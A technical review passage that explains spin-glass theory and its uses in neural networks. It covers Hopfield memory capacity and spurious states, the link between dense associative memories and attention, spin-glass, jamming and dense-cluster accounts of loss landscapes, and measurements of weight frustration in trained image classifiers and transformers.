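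*Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I* (Coolen, 2001) shows that equal mixtures of stored patterns are stable only if they combine an odd number of patterns and there is little noise. Noise means that neurons sometimes take the state opposite to the one their input favors, and a temperature T sets how often this happens. When the number of stored patterns is small and fixed, the patterns remain stable up to T = 1, but mixtures exist only below about T = 0.46. Noise between these two temperatures therefore removes the mixtures, which are false memories, while the stored patterns remain stable.

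### Crosstalk

With many patterns, it is easier to look at the input to a single neuron. Suppose the network is in pattern 1. Multiplying the input to neuron i by the value that the neuron should have gives

ξᵢ¹hᵢ ≈ 1 + (1/N) Σ ξᵢ¹ ξᵢᵃ ξⱼᵃ ξⱼ¹

where the sum runs over all the other patterns a and all the other neurons j. The 1 is the signal, which comes from pattern 1 itself. The rest is *crosstalk*, interference from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, it is a sum of about pN random signs divided by N, with a mean of zero and a variance of about p/N. This ratio, the number of patterns per neuron, is the *load* α.

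A neuron flips to the wrong value if its crosstalk is below −1. At a load of 0.1, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.32, so roughly one neuron in 1,300 flips. Hopfield used a similar estimate to explain his simulations with 100 neurons. When the network stored five patterns, they were almost always stable. When it stored fifteen, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, while the rest drifted to quite different states. He put the *storage capacity* at about 0.15N patterns for N neurons.

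The estimate covers only the first step. Once a few neurons have flipped, they change the input to all the others, which can cause more errors. The errors also depend on the stored patterns, so treating the crosstalk as independent noise is no longer valid.

### The phase diagram

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, solved this problem with the replica method, treating the random patterns as quenched disorder. Without noise, the overlap m between the network's final state and the pattern that it should recall satisfies

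m = erf(m / √(2αr))

where erf is the error function, which describes the tails of a bell curve. The factor r measures how much the feedback of errors amplifies the crosstalk. Ignoring the feedback means setting r = 1, and Coolen notes that this predicts a capacity of 2/π, or about 0.64 patterns per neuron. When r is calculated together with m, the capacity is only 0.138.

The failure is abrupt. Just below the limit m is 0.967, so fewer than 2% of the neurons are wrong. Above it, the only solution is m = 0. The full picture without noise has four ranges:

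| Patterns per neuron | Lowest-energy states | Other stable states |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.03 | stored patterns | mixtures, spin-glass states |
| 0.03 to 0.051 | stored patterns | spin-glass states |
| 0.051 to 0.138 | spin-glass states | stored patterns |
| above 0.138 | spin-glass states | no stored patterns |

In this table, a stored pattern may include a few errors. In the spin-glass states, which Amit and colleagues call "truly 'spurious'", the neurons are frozen but have no substantial overlap with any stored pattern.

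Between 0.051 and 0.138 stored patterns per neuron, the network can still recall patterns even though its lowest-energy states don't correspond to any of them. A perfect search for the lowest energy would therefore return the wrong answer. Recall works because the network starts near a stored pattern, and energy barriers with a height proportional to the number of neurons, N, keep it there.

The result also settled a disagreement. Two other researchers had proved that patterns are exactly stable only up to N/(2 ln N), which for 1,000 neurons is 72 patterns rather than 138. Amit and colleagues showed that both limits are right, because the lower one requires every neuron to be correct and the higher one allows a small share of errors.

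Their calculation assumed that all replicas have the same overlap, the assumption that failed for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. Correcting it here changes the capacity only slightly, from 0.1379 to 0.1382 according to Dehghani. Above that limit, the theory matches simulations less well. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), a longer paper by the same three physicists, reports that overlaps with the stored memories do not drop all the way to zero there, although there are too many errors for useful recall.

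### Spurious states as a diagnosis

Hopfield had seen spurious states in simulations of a 30-neuron network that stored five patterns. When he started the network from random configurations, about 85% of the runs ended in a stored memory and 5% very near one, but 10% ended in "stable states of no obvious meaning". Spin-glass theory explained such states as compromises between couplings that different patterns pull in different directions. This was the first use of frustration to diagnose a fault in what a network had stored.

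Spin-glass theory worked for these networks for two reasons. The couplings were known exactly because a formula had set them, and the network descends the energy, so an extra minimum is a wrong answer that the network will give to some cue. Neither condition is guaranteed when a researcher infers couplings from the activity of a trained network.

Even in this favourable case, the amount of frustration is a poor indicator of whether the memory works. We can estimate the frustration index for a network of 1,000 neurons from the energies that Amit and colleagues derived. With 50 random patterns, recall is almost perfect and the index is about 0.41. With 500 patterns, recall fails completely and the index is about 0.45. Both values are close to the maximum of 0.5 because each coupling sums contributions from many patterns, and any single pattern agrees with only slightly more than half of the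 total coupling strength. The overlap with the stored patterns clearly distinguishes the two cases, but calculating it requires knowing the patterns.

### Dense associative memories

A *dense associative memory* stores more by making the energy respond more sharply to a close match. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the original energy with

E = −Σ F(ξᵃ · s)

where ξᵃ · s is the sum of ξᵢᵃsᵢ over all neurons, and the outer sum runs over the patterns. Choosing F(x) = x² gives the Hopfield network again, apart from constants. Higher powers favour one strong match over many weak ones.

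*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) derives the capacity from the same comparison of signal and crosstalk. For F(x) = xⁿ, the signal grows as Nⁿ⁻¹. Each other pattern typically has a match of only about √N, so K patterns produce crosstalk of about √(K Nⁿ⁻¹). The signal exceeds the crosstalk as long as K is small compared with Nⁿ⁻¹. A formula that Dehghani gives for recall without any errors puts the capacity of 100 neurons at about 11 patterns for n = 2, 360 for n = 3 and 7,200 for n = 4. An exponential F raises the limit to nearly 2^(N/2) random patterns, though the limit is lower if the network must also repair damaged cues.

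The loop test does not apply to the model that achieves this gain, because the test multiplies the signs of pairwise couplings around a loop, and with n = 3 the energy contains products of three spins. Adding hidden neurons that represent the memories restores pairwise connections. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a design of this kind whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons.

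### The link to attention

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, rely on an operation called *attention*. It compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of a set of value vectors. A dense associative memory with continuous values and an exponential F does almost the same thing. Its update is

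x_new = Σ wₐ ξᵃ, with wₐ proportional to exp(β ξᵃ · x)

where β is an inverse temperature. If the stored patterns serve as both keys and values, and β is 1/√d for vectors of dimension d, this is exactly the standard attention formula. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) attributes the theorem to Ramsauer and colleagues.

The match holds for only one update. Dehghani notes that a full transformer adds keys and values that differ because they are trained separately, several attention operations in parallel, and other kinds of layers in between. A transformer also passes its input through a fixed stack of different layers instead of repeating one update until the result settles. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a language model to end up in a minimum of this energy.

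Spin-glass theory can still describe some of what attention does. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) considers a network that receives only noisy copies of hidden patterns, several for each pattern. These copies serve as keys and values. If β is too low, crosstalk from the other patterns obscures the right one. If β is too high, nearly all the weight falls on the closest copy, and attention returns that copy with its noise. At intermediate values of β, attention averages the copies of the right pattern and recovers the original about as well as a majority vote would.

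The collapse onto one copy is mathematically the freezing transition of the random energy model, a simple spin glass in which every state has an independent random energy. Alemanno treats this freezing as the counterpart of the Hopfield network's spin-glass phase. But the random energy model has no pairwise couplings, so its freezing involves no frustrated loops. The best accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing images came after the freezing point, so freezing isn't always a fault.

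### Couplings from a formula and from training

Most of these results are about untrained networks. Hopfield, and Amit and colleagues, used a formula to set the couplings from random patterns, and the capacities of dense memories depend on the same assumption. In Alemanno's theory the keys are the raw examples. The link to attention is an algebraic identity, so it holds for both trained and untrained layers, but only under the conditions above.

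Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, calls Hebb's rule "Machine Memorization" to distinguish it from learning. Krotov and Hopfield instead trained a dense associative memory to classify MNIST digits, and its learned patterns became prototypes of digits rather than copies of particular images. Spurious minima are harder to identify in such a network because there is no list of stored items to compare them with.

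Thériault also studied dense networks that learn from data generated by a second network, the teacher, whose patterns are random. If the learner is given the teacher's settings, such as its temperature and number of patterns, it can learn in exactly the range where a network that had memorised random patterns would be a spin glass and its storage would fail.

Many image generators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training pictures and then turn pure noise into new ones. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* describes work by Krotov and colleagues that treats these models as a kind of modern Hopfield network. As the training data grows, the energy landscape becomes so rugged that the network is more likely to settle on a made-up memory, in this case a new picture, than on a real one.

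## Is the loss landscape of a deep network like a spin glass?

In a Hopfield network, the neurons change while the connections stay fixed. Training changes the connections, so physicists who study it treat the network's *weights*, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, as the variables. The energy is the *loss*, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. The examples supply the quenched disorder because they stay fixed while the weights change. The *loss landscape* is the loss as a function of all the weights.

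Networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). Starting from random weights, the computer works out which way the loss slopes on a small random batch of examples, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. This resembles a *quench*, in which a physicist suddenly cools a hot, disordered material. A quenched glass gets stuck well above its ground state, but large networks routinely reach a training loss close to zero. Either most of the landscape's many valleys are good enough, or it has no bad valleys to get stuck in.

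Frustration can also be defined for deep networks, using the terms of the loss rather than loops. Each training example adds one term. Under Cugliandolo's general definition, the system is frustrated if the weights that minimize the total loss leave some terms above their own minimum. If one set of weights minimizes every term, the network is unfrustrated, however complicated the rest of its landscape may be.

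### The spherical spin-glass model

The best-known attempt to derive a spin glass from a deep network is by Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. They considered a network of ReLUs, units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Any path from an input to the output is then either open or closed, and the network's output is a sum over paths:

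Y = q Σ Xₚ Aₚ wₚ₁ wₚ₂ … wₚH

Here Xₚ is the input value at the start of path p, Aₚ is 1 if the path is open and 0 if it is closed, and the w's are the weights along the path, one for each of the H layers of weights. The constant q sets the scale.

To get from this formula to a spin glass, they assumed that every path has its own independent random input, although in a real network many paths start from the same input. They also assumed that all paths are equally likely to be open, whatever the input. Further assumptions reduced the weights to Λ distinct values, spread evenly through the network, with a fixed sum of squares. With three layers of weights, the loss then becomes, apart from constants,

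L = (1/Λ) Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ, with Σ wᵢ² = Λ

This is the energy of the *spherical 3-spin glass*. Its "spins" can take any value as long as their squares add up to Λ, and each random coupling joins three of them, so Toulouse's loop test does not apply.

Mathematicians had already worked out where this energy has its *critical points*, where the slope is zero. For large Λ, the local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest energy. With three layers, the band runs from −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, so even its worst minima are within about 1.5% of the best. Critical points above the band are almost all saddles with many downhill directions, which descent can escape. Getting from a typical minimum to the lowest one requires crossing barriers that grow in proportion to Λ, which takes exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues argued that finding the lowest minimum isn't worthwhile, since the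 lowest training loss often goes with overfitting.

In this account, the landscape's roughness is harmless. The test used 1,000 networks, each with a single hidden layer of 25 to 500 units, trained on a shrunken version of MNIST. The final losses clustered more tightly in larger networks, as in simulations of the spin glass. But a network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, and the spherical model with products of two weights has just two minima, which are mirror images of each other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a band crowded with minima.

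The assumptions were the main weakness. A follow-up, *Open Problem* (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, 2015), called them "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some could be dropped. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) counted seven and pointed out that the correct labels have disappeared from the final formula. Relabeling every training image would leave the loss unchanged, so this model cannot describe what a network has learned.

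Kawaguchi dropped five of the seven assumptions and arrived at a very different landscape, in which every local minimum is global. But he still had to assume that paths open independently of the input, which effectively makes the network linear. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the spin-glass derivation beyond ReLUs in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), and described the original assumptions as "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later researchers stopped deriving such explicit links and instead used spin-glass-like functions as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

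### Ageing without barriers

One can also compare how the two systems change over time, without the derivation. In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four kinds of network on standard image datasets, from networks with tens of thousands of weights to an 18-layer network with about 20 million. They compared the training dynamics with those of a spherical 3-spin glass after a quench.

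Their main measurement was the mean-square displacement of the M weights between a time t_w and a later time t_w + t:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w))²

For the spherical spin glass, Δ is related to the overlap q from the first section by Δ = 2(1 − q). In a system in a steady state, Δ depends only on the time t between the two measurements. In a glass it also depends on t_w, because the system moves more slowly the longer ago the quench was. Physicists call this *ageing*.

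The large networks aged while their loss was falling, but stopped once it came close to zero. After that the weights drifted at random along the bottom of the landscape, at a rate set by the noise in SGD. (The 18-layer network did not run long enough to show this clearly.) The 3-spin glass kept ageing and stayed stuck in high, wide minima. A network with only ten hidden units, trained on the same data as one of the large networks, behaved much more like the glass:

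| | 3-spin glass | Large networks | Ten hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final energy or loss | well above the lowest | near zero | above zero |
| Ageing | persists | stops near zero loss | present |
| Plateau in Δ | yes | no | yes |

A plateau in Δ means that the system moves a short distance and then stays trapped for a while before moving on.

Ageing on its own is poor evidence for separate valleys, because nearly flat directions in the landscape can also cause it. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the networks' slowdown to a growing number of these directions, along which there is little slope to follow, rather than to higher and higher barriers. A system of this size would need an exponentially long time to cross large barriers, and the networks reached low loss much sooner than that. One of the four networks was also close to a model that provably has no barriers if its hidden layer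 is wide enough, and it aged like the others. The 3-spin glass also slows down because of nearly flat directions on the time scales that a simulation can reach.

### Jamming

The contrast between large and small networks suggests a transition at some size in between. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) compares this transition to *jamming*, which happens when grains are packed into a box until they can no longer avoid pressing against each other. Every grain has room and the energy is zero until the density reaches a critical value, above which some grains must overlap.

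In a network, the N weights correspond to the positions of the grains, and each of the P training examples is a constraint. The ratio P/N corresponds to the density. The loss here is a *hinge loss*, which is exactly zero for an example that the network classifies correctly by a set margin. A network is *over-parameterised* if it has enough weights to fit all its examples and *under-parameterised* if it does not.

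Geiger and colleagues also explained why bad minima should disappear in large networks. Suppose training is stuck at a minimum where the loss is above zero:

1. At a smooth minimum, the loss cannot curve downward in any direction.
2. The curvature of the network's own output bends the loss downward along some fraction C₀ of the N directions.
3. Each unsatisfied example can counteract this along at most one direction, so at least C₀N examples must be unsatisfied.
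4. There are only P examples in total. If N is greater than P/C₀, there are too few of them to hold the weights in a bad minimum.

For networks with a smooth activation function, the measured C₀ is about 0.43, which rules out bad minima above roughly 2.3 weights per example. With ReLUs, the loss has sharp creases that can also hold the weights in place, and the limit rises to 4. The argument is not a full proof, because it assumes that C₀ stays above zero as networks grow. It also requires the weights to affect the output, so a badly initialised network that passes no signal can get stuck at any size.

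In practice the transition came much earlier than these limits. When ReLU networks with about 8,000 weights were trained on random data with random labels, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about 0.75 per weight, roughly a quarter of all examples, between 2.8 and 2.9 examples per weight. Networks with two, three and five hidden layers gave the same result.

On the over-parameterised side of this transition, the training constraints are unfrustrated. On the under-parameterised side, they appear frustrated because gradient descent does not satisfy them all, though better weights may exist. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, note one exception, which is that if the same input appears twice with different labels, the loss can stay above zero no matter how many weights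 the network has. They also found that the error on new images peaks at the transition and then falls as the network grows further. Stopping training early removed the peak.

### Connected solutions and missing cages

If large networks had the barriers of a spin glass, the weights could not move from one good solution to another without passing through high loss. Baity-Jesi and colleagues cite several results against this. Freeman and Bruna showed in 2016 that in certain ReLU networks a path can join two solutions without the loss rising much, and that the rise shrinks as the network grows. Sagun and colleagues found in experiments that some pairs of solutions have no barrier even on the straight line between them.

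Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, looked for trapping directly. They compared the networks with structural glasses, such as window glass, where neighbouring particles form a *cage* that holds each particle for a time before it escapes. They trained about 10,000 networks with six hidden layers, mainly to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. After initial training with SGD, they switched to gradient descent with added thermal noise so they could set a temperature, as in a physics experiment.

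Kerr Winter and Janssen found no caging in any of their networks, large or small. In the over-parameterised ones, the weights moved freely over flat regions at zero loss. Small networks showed a short plateau in the displacement, but it was still present at zero temperature, so it could not come from thermal noise slowly driving the weights out of a cage. They suggest that the valleys in the loss landscape are long and irregular and have no typical width, unlike the roughly round cages in a glass.

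Some glassy features did appear. At low temperatures, under-parameterised networks aged, and so did networks trained with *regularisation*, an extra term in the loss that penalises large weights. This term pulls every weight towards zero while the data pull many of them away, so even a network with plenty of weights cannot fully satisfy both. Over-parameterised networks without regularisation did not age. Baity-Jesi and colleagues had seen ageing in such networks, but only during the descent. Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring after SGD had brought the loss down, so the two results are compatible.

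### Rare dense regions

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions and Modern Artificial Neural Networks* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews an explanation of how a landscape with countless traps can be easy to descend. The explanation comes from simple models in which the mathematics is tractable. The simplest is the *binary perceptron*, a network with no hidden layer and N weights, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total.

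If the inputs and labels are random, the perceptron can fit up to about 0.833N examples. Below that limit there are exponentially many solutions, but almost all of them are isolated, with no other solution nearby. There are also exponentially many local minima that misclassify some examples, and an algorithm that samples the landscape as a thermal system would gets stuck in them, as it would in a glass.

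Other simple algorithms nevertheless find solutions, because a tiny minority of solutions lie close together in dense clusters. To detect these clusters, physicists weighted each solution by the number of other solutions within a given distance, raised to a power y. A large y picks out the most crowded regions, which an equally weighted average misses. Solutions in these regions attract many local search algorithms and also tend to classify new data well.

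At about 0.77N examples, the dense region appears to break into separate pieces. Between 0.77N and 0.833N, solutions still exist, but physicists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find them. In both this model and a slightly richer one, with a fixed random first layer and trainable binary weights in the second, adding weights takes the problem from impossible, to possible but apparently hard, to easy. The jamming picture has only the impossible and easy stages.

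Even in the easy stage, isolated solutions that do badly on new data vastly outnumber the good ones, so the number of minima does not predict whether training will succeed. The outcome depends on which states the dynamics can reach, as in the Hopfield network at moderate load.

These calculations are for binary weights and artificial data, so they do not show that the weights of a large language model lie in a dense cluster. They do show how the two older views could both be right. Most solutions can be as isolated as in a glass while training moves through a connected region that contains only a tiny fraction of all solutions.

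### Glassy behaviour in parity learning

Some tasks produce glass-like behaviour even in an over-parameterised network. Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, trained small transformers with about 27,000 weights to compute parities. At each position in a string of bits, the network must output whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Flipping an early bit reverses every later answer, which makes the answers near the end of the string hard to learn.

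Ma trained many copies of a network on the same examples, varying only the starting weights and the randomness of training, and treated the copies as replicas. Each output is a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means the network is undecided. Three averages summarise the results: the alignment of the outputs with the truth, their squared size, which measures confidence, and the product of two copies' outputs for the same input, which measures agreement. Copies that are confident but disagree correspond to a spin glass with many frozen states.

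With 64 training examples and strings of 11 bits, all 100 copies fitted every example. On new strings, their answers for the last four positions were right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, yet their confidence was 0.985 out of 1. Agreement between copies was only about 0.23. Gradient descent did not find the rule, although the same 64 examples are enough for linear algebra to recover all of it if one assumes that each answer is the parity of some subset of the bits.

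The disagreement between trained copies of the network is frozen, as in a glass, but the training constraints are not frustrated, because every copy satisfies all of them. The copies differ because the network can represent many functions that fit the same examples.

With 1,280 examples, all 16 copies in one experiment learned to get at least 80% of complete strings right, but every one later fell below 50% and then recovered, often more than once. Ma calls the fall a *retreat*. During most retreats, confidence dropped along with accuracy. A retreating copy's outputs lost most of their resemblance to its earlier ones within 10 to 25 passes through the data, so it was not frozen.

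The training procedure is part of the cause. In 84 matched pairs of runs that had learned the task, 79 runs ended in the accurate state when the learning rate was then lowered, compared with 59 when it stayed constant. A different architecture, a convolutional network, learned from fewer examples and stayed accurate without lowering the learning rate.

Copies disagreed in both over-parameterised and under-parameterised networks. The networks with small training sets had 6 to 35 times as many weights as bits to fit, while the largest retreating group had 18 times as many bits as weights. So the ratio that governs jamming does not by itself determine whether separate runs learn the same function. Ma does not claim a true phase of matter, since the experiments cover only a few sizes and one kind of task.

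### Which regimes are glassy?

Training is most like a glass when the weights cannot meet all the demands on them at once. An under-parameterised network has too few weights to fit every example, and in a regularised one, reducing the penalty conflicts with fitting the data. Large networks without regularisation can fit every example, and their solutions seem to be connected. Training still slows down before it reaches a solution, but mostly because the loss landscape becomes flat. The perceptron and parity results show that even when all the constraints can be satisfied, an algorithm may have difficulty finding a solution, or many different functions may satisfy them. Most of this evidence comes from small networks and image or toy data, and Spigler and colleagues found that the structure of the data also shifts the transition considerably.

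The roughness of a loss landscape does not by itself show whether a network's learned concepts agree. Over-parameterised networks fit random labels without getting stuck, although those labels follow no rule. The binary perceptron's landscape, by contrast, is full of traps and isolated solutions even when a second perceptron supplies all the labels and a single consistent rule therefore explains every example.

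Low loss along a path between two solutions is no guarantee either, because it covers only the training examples. Two networks on the path could give different answers on all other inputs, as Ma's copies did. Ma also compared 50 copies that had lost the rule with 66 that were still accurate, and found no clear difference in the slope or the extremes of curvature of their loss on unseen strings. If these measurements cannot distinguish a network that currently applies the rule from one that has lost it, they are unlikely to reveal a conflict between two of a network's concepts.

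## Are the weights of trained networks frustrated?

A network's weights are fixed once training ends, so they can be treated as quenched couplings, with the neurons as spins. A Hopfield network has the same arrangement, but its couplings are set by a formula instead of gradient descent. Wendin and colleagues treated seven trained image classifiers this way and measured their frustration index. It was consistently lower than in randomised versions of the same networks, but still high.

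### From a network to a signed graph

Wendin and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, and a connection for each weight, with the same sign and size as the weight. Signals in these networks travel only forwards, but the loop test doesn't use direction, so the graph has no arrows. It also leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs.

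All seven networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The graph has a separate connection for each position, so it has far more connections than the network has weights. ResNet18 has 11.7 million trainable parameters but 2.8 billion connections.

The greedy heuristic chooses which spin to flip using each neuron's *row sum*. The row sum of neuron i is Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ over the neurons j connected to it, which equals the total strength of its satisfied connections minus that of its violated ones. The heuristic repeatedly flips the spin with the most negative row sum until no row sum is negative.

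### Frustrated loops and the direction of response

A frustrated loop in this graph can make an output rise with an input in one range and fall in another. Suppose an input x reaches an output y through two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

The path through h₁ is positive and the path through h₂ is negative. Together they form a loop with one negative connection, so the loop is frustrated. As x rises from 0 to 1, only the first path is active and y rises from 0 to 1. Above x = 1, the second path lowers y faster than the first raises it, and y reaches 0 again at x = 2.

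If all four spins start at +1, only the connection from h₂ to y is violated, and it accounts for 2 of the total strength of 5. The row sum of h₂ is 1 − 2 = −1. Flipping h₂ satisfies that connection but violates the weaker one from x to h₂. No row sum is now negative, and the index is 1/5.

If a network has no frustrated loop, all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. By the balance theorem, its neurons can be split into two groups so that flipping the sign of every activity in one group makes all the weights positive. ReLUs, and most other operations in these networks, never lower their output when their input rises. Raising the inputs, after the sign flips, therefore never lowers the activity of any later neuron, including the outputs. Such a network is *monotone*, meaning that each input and output has a fixed direction, and moving the inputs in their directions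 never moves an output against its own.

A network's outputs can respond monotonically even if it has a frustrated loop. If the −2 in the example were −0.5, the loop would still be frustrated, but y would never fall. It would rise half as fast once x passed 1. Wendin and colleagues prove that the absence of frustrated loops is necessary only if all hidden neurons must respond monotonically too.

Ordinary computation often requires frustration. For example, the exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so raising the first input raises the output if the second is 0 and lowers it if the second is 1. No monotone network can do this, so any ReLU network that computes exclusive-or must contain a frustrated loop.

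### Seven image classifiers

The seven networks were ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet, ResNet18, and two versions each of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, all trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Wendin and colleagues ran the heuristic 80 times on each network, flipping a million randomly chosen neurons before each run to vary the starting point. They also made 80 copies of each network under each of three null models and ran the heuristic twice on every copy.

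| Weights | What stays the same | Frustration index |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | everything | about 0.4 |
| Shuffled within each layer | the layer's values and the repeated filters | higher than trained |
| Shuffled across layers | the connections and the overall set of values | higher again |
| Drawn afresh, as before training | the connections and the repeated filters | about 0.5 |

The order of the first three rows was the same in all seven networks. The differences were small, but their p-values were below 10⁻⁵⁰.

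For about 500 images, the researchers also examined the *active subnetwork*, the part of the network that affects its answer to a given image. They removed every neuron whose ReLU output was zero and every output unit except the one for the predicted category. In the two-path example, an input between 0 and 1 switches off h₂ and leaves a single path with no loop. The active subnetworks of the seven classifiers were still frustrated, but nearly always less so than the full network.

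### Testing the direction of response

The heuristic also gives each input and output a spin, which predicts its direction of change. To test the predictions, Wendin and colleagues changed the pixels of 1,000 images by random amounts in the predicted directions, 100 times per image. They recorded the fraction Ω of outputs that moved in their predicted directions. In a monotone network, Ω would always be 1. With some frustration, positive and negative paths have opposing effects, and the index does not determine which effect is larger for a given image. The researchers therefore counted values of Ω far below one half as well as far above it.

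Their measure λ is the largest number for which Ω differs from 0.5 by at least λ in at least a fraction 2λ of the trials. For example, a λ of 0.2 means that in 40% of trials, at least 70% or at most 30% of the outputs moved in the predicted direction. λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the trained networks and almost never exceeded 0.05 for the two controls. For a given image, Ω usually stayed on the same side of 0.5 however large the change was.

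One control used freshly drawn weights. The other kept the trained weights but, according to the main description, replaced the predicted directions of both inputs and outputs with random ones. The second control is weak because a random set of directions for 1,000 outputs matches any movement about half the time, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so λ would be close to zero whatever the network did. Randomizing only the input directions would be a better control, and a figure caption in the paper suggests that the researchers may have done this instead.

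### How much the comparison shows

The very low p-values come from comparing repeated runs on one trained network with runs on its shuffled copies. They show that the difference isn't due to where the heuristic started or how the weights were shuffled. They are weak evidence about neural networks in general, because only seven were tested. If each network were equally likely to fall above or below its null model, all seven would fall below with probability 1/128. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because all seven networks were trained on the same image dataset and two of the architectures appear twice.

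The heuristic gives only an upper bound on each index, and no exact method can check the bounds for graphs of this size. According to Vaccario and colleagues, exact methods can handle up to about 100,000 connections, and some heuristics have handled about 700,000. The graphs here have between 280 million and 2.8 billion connections. The bounds could also be tighter for some networks than others. Wendin and colleagues note that repeated filters give many neurons identical row sums, so these neurons flip together, which makes the search easier. Shuffling across layers destroys the repetition, so part of the apparent increase in frustration may come from a harder search.

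Much of the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 may come from the values of the weights rather than their arrangement. Freshly drawn networks and those shuffled within layers have the same connections and the same repeated filters, with values in random positions, so they differ only in the values themselves. If training makes a few weights much larger than the rest, for example, satisfying those few reduces the index. The arrangement that training produced accounts only for the remaining gap between the trained and shuffled networks.

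Even that gap could have a simple cause. Neither shuffle preserves each neuron's share of positive weights. If many neurons have weights mostly of one sign, flipping the mostly negative neurons removes a lot of frustration without any intricate organisation of loops. Vaccario and colleagues report that the choice of null model can reverse a conclusion about social networks. Triangles of three mutual enemies are rarer than chance if the null model preserves each person's share of positive relations, but more common than chance if it gives everyone the same expected share. A null model that preserved each neuron's share of positive weights would show how much of the gap remains.

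The active subnetworks need a separate null model, since a sparser graph tends to have a lower index even if its weights are random. A neuron with d random connections can satisfy more connection strength than it violates, but the surplus grows only as √d while the total strength grows as d. The index of a random network is therefore below 0.5 by an amount proportional to 1/√d. Removing half of the connections at every neuron would increase this gap by about 40%. The same effect makes it unsafe to compare ShuffleNet, which averages 72 connections per neuron, directly with ResNet18, which averages 928.

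Wendin and colleagues suggest that low frustration could be a form of *implicit regularisation*, the tendency of training to find simple functions even when nothing explicitly requires it. But they studied networks only after training, and did not test whether less frustrated networks classify new images better.

None of this measures whether a network's concepts are consistent with each other. If a network's only weights are positive ones from a single input to two outputs, "the animal is alive" and "the animal is dead", it has no frustrated loop and is monotone, yet it raises both outputs together. Conversely, a network that computes exclusive-or without error is frustrated but not inconsistent.

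### Transformers

*Ising models of deep neural networks* (Stosic, Stosic and Stosic, 2022) had already compared trained and shuffled weights in eleven transformers for language and images. It also treated neurons as spins, and it estimated the lowest energy per spin with a random walk through the possible energies. Shuffling leaves the total strength of the weights unchanged, so whichever version of a network, trained or shuffled, has the lower minimum energy also has the lower frustration index.

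The trained weights gave a lower energy than the shuffled weights in nine of the eleven networks. The difference was large for BERT-base (−2.01 against −0.52) but small for GPT-2 (−1.79 against −1.67). One network tied, and in GPT-2 medium the trained weights gave the higher energy (−0.33 against −0.52). The shuffle moved weights between layers, so it also scattered any large weights that training had concentrated in particular places.

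We can infer little from these energies about how a transformer responds to its input. Stosic and colleagues left out the residual connections, which carry each layer's input around it unchanged, and added together the weights that produce queries, keys and values. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so a positive weight can raise or lower the result depending on the sign of the other factor. The proof that links frustrated loops to monotonicity does not cover this multiplication.

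The signs of trained weights may help to explain why the index stays so close to its random value. In a fully connected layer without frustration, the sign of each weight is the product of its two neurons' spins. The table of signs is then a single column multiplied by a single row, which is the simplest pattern a matrix can have. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, found no such structure in the image networks ResNet18 and MLP-Mixer or in the language model TinyLlama. Combining a few of these simple patterns did not approximate the sign tables well, and the tables' *singular values*, which measure the strength of the patterns in a matrix, closely resembled those of random signs.

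If every weight counts equally, a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and purely random signs has a frustration index of at least about 0.47. A trained layer's index could be somewhat lower, since one unusually strong pattern would hardly affect a comparison of all the singular values.

Sakai and Ichikawa also tracked a transformer during training and found that few weights passed through zero, so most kept their random initial sign. Their tests covered models with about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, and signs persisted more in the larger ones. Training can still reduce the index without changing any signs, by shrinking violated weights and enlarging satisfied ones.

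Structure may also appear only when several layers are considered together. Stosic and colleagues found almost no difference between trained and shuffled weights in models built from a few layers of a transformer. The difference grew as they added layers and levelled off once the models included about half of the network. This is consistent with the signs inside single layers looking random.

### From one energy to many states

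The 80 runs on each trained image classifier ended at nearly the same index, and Wendin and colleagues conclude from this that the energy landscape is not very rugged near its lowest points. But minima with almost equal energies can be far apart, as in the spherical spin glass. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the overlaps between the spin configurations.

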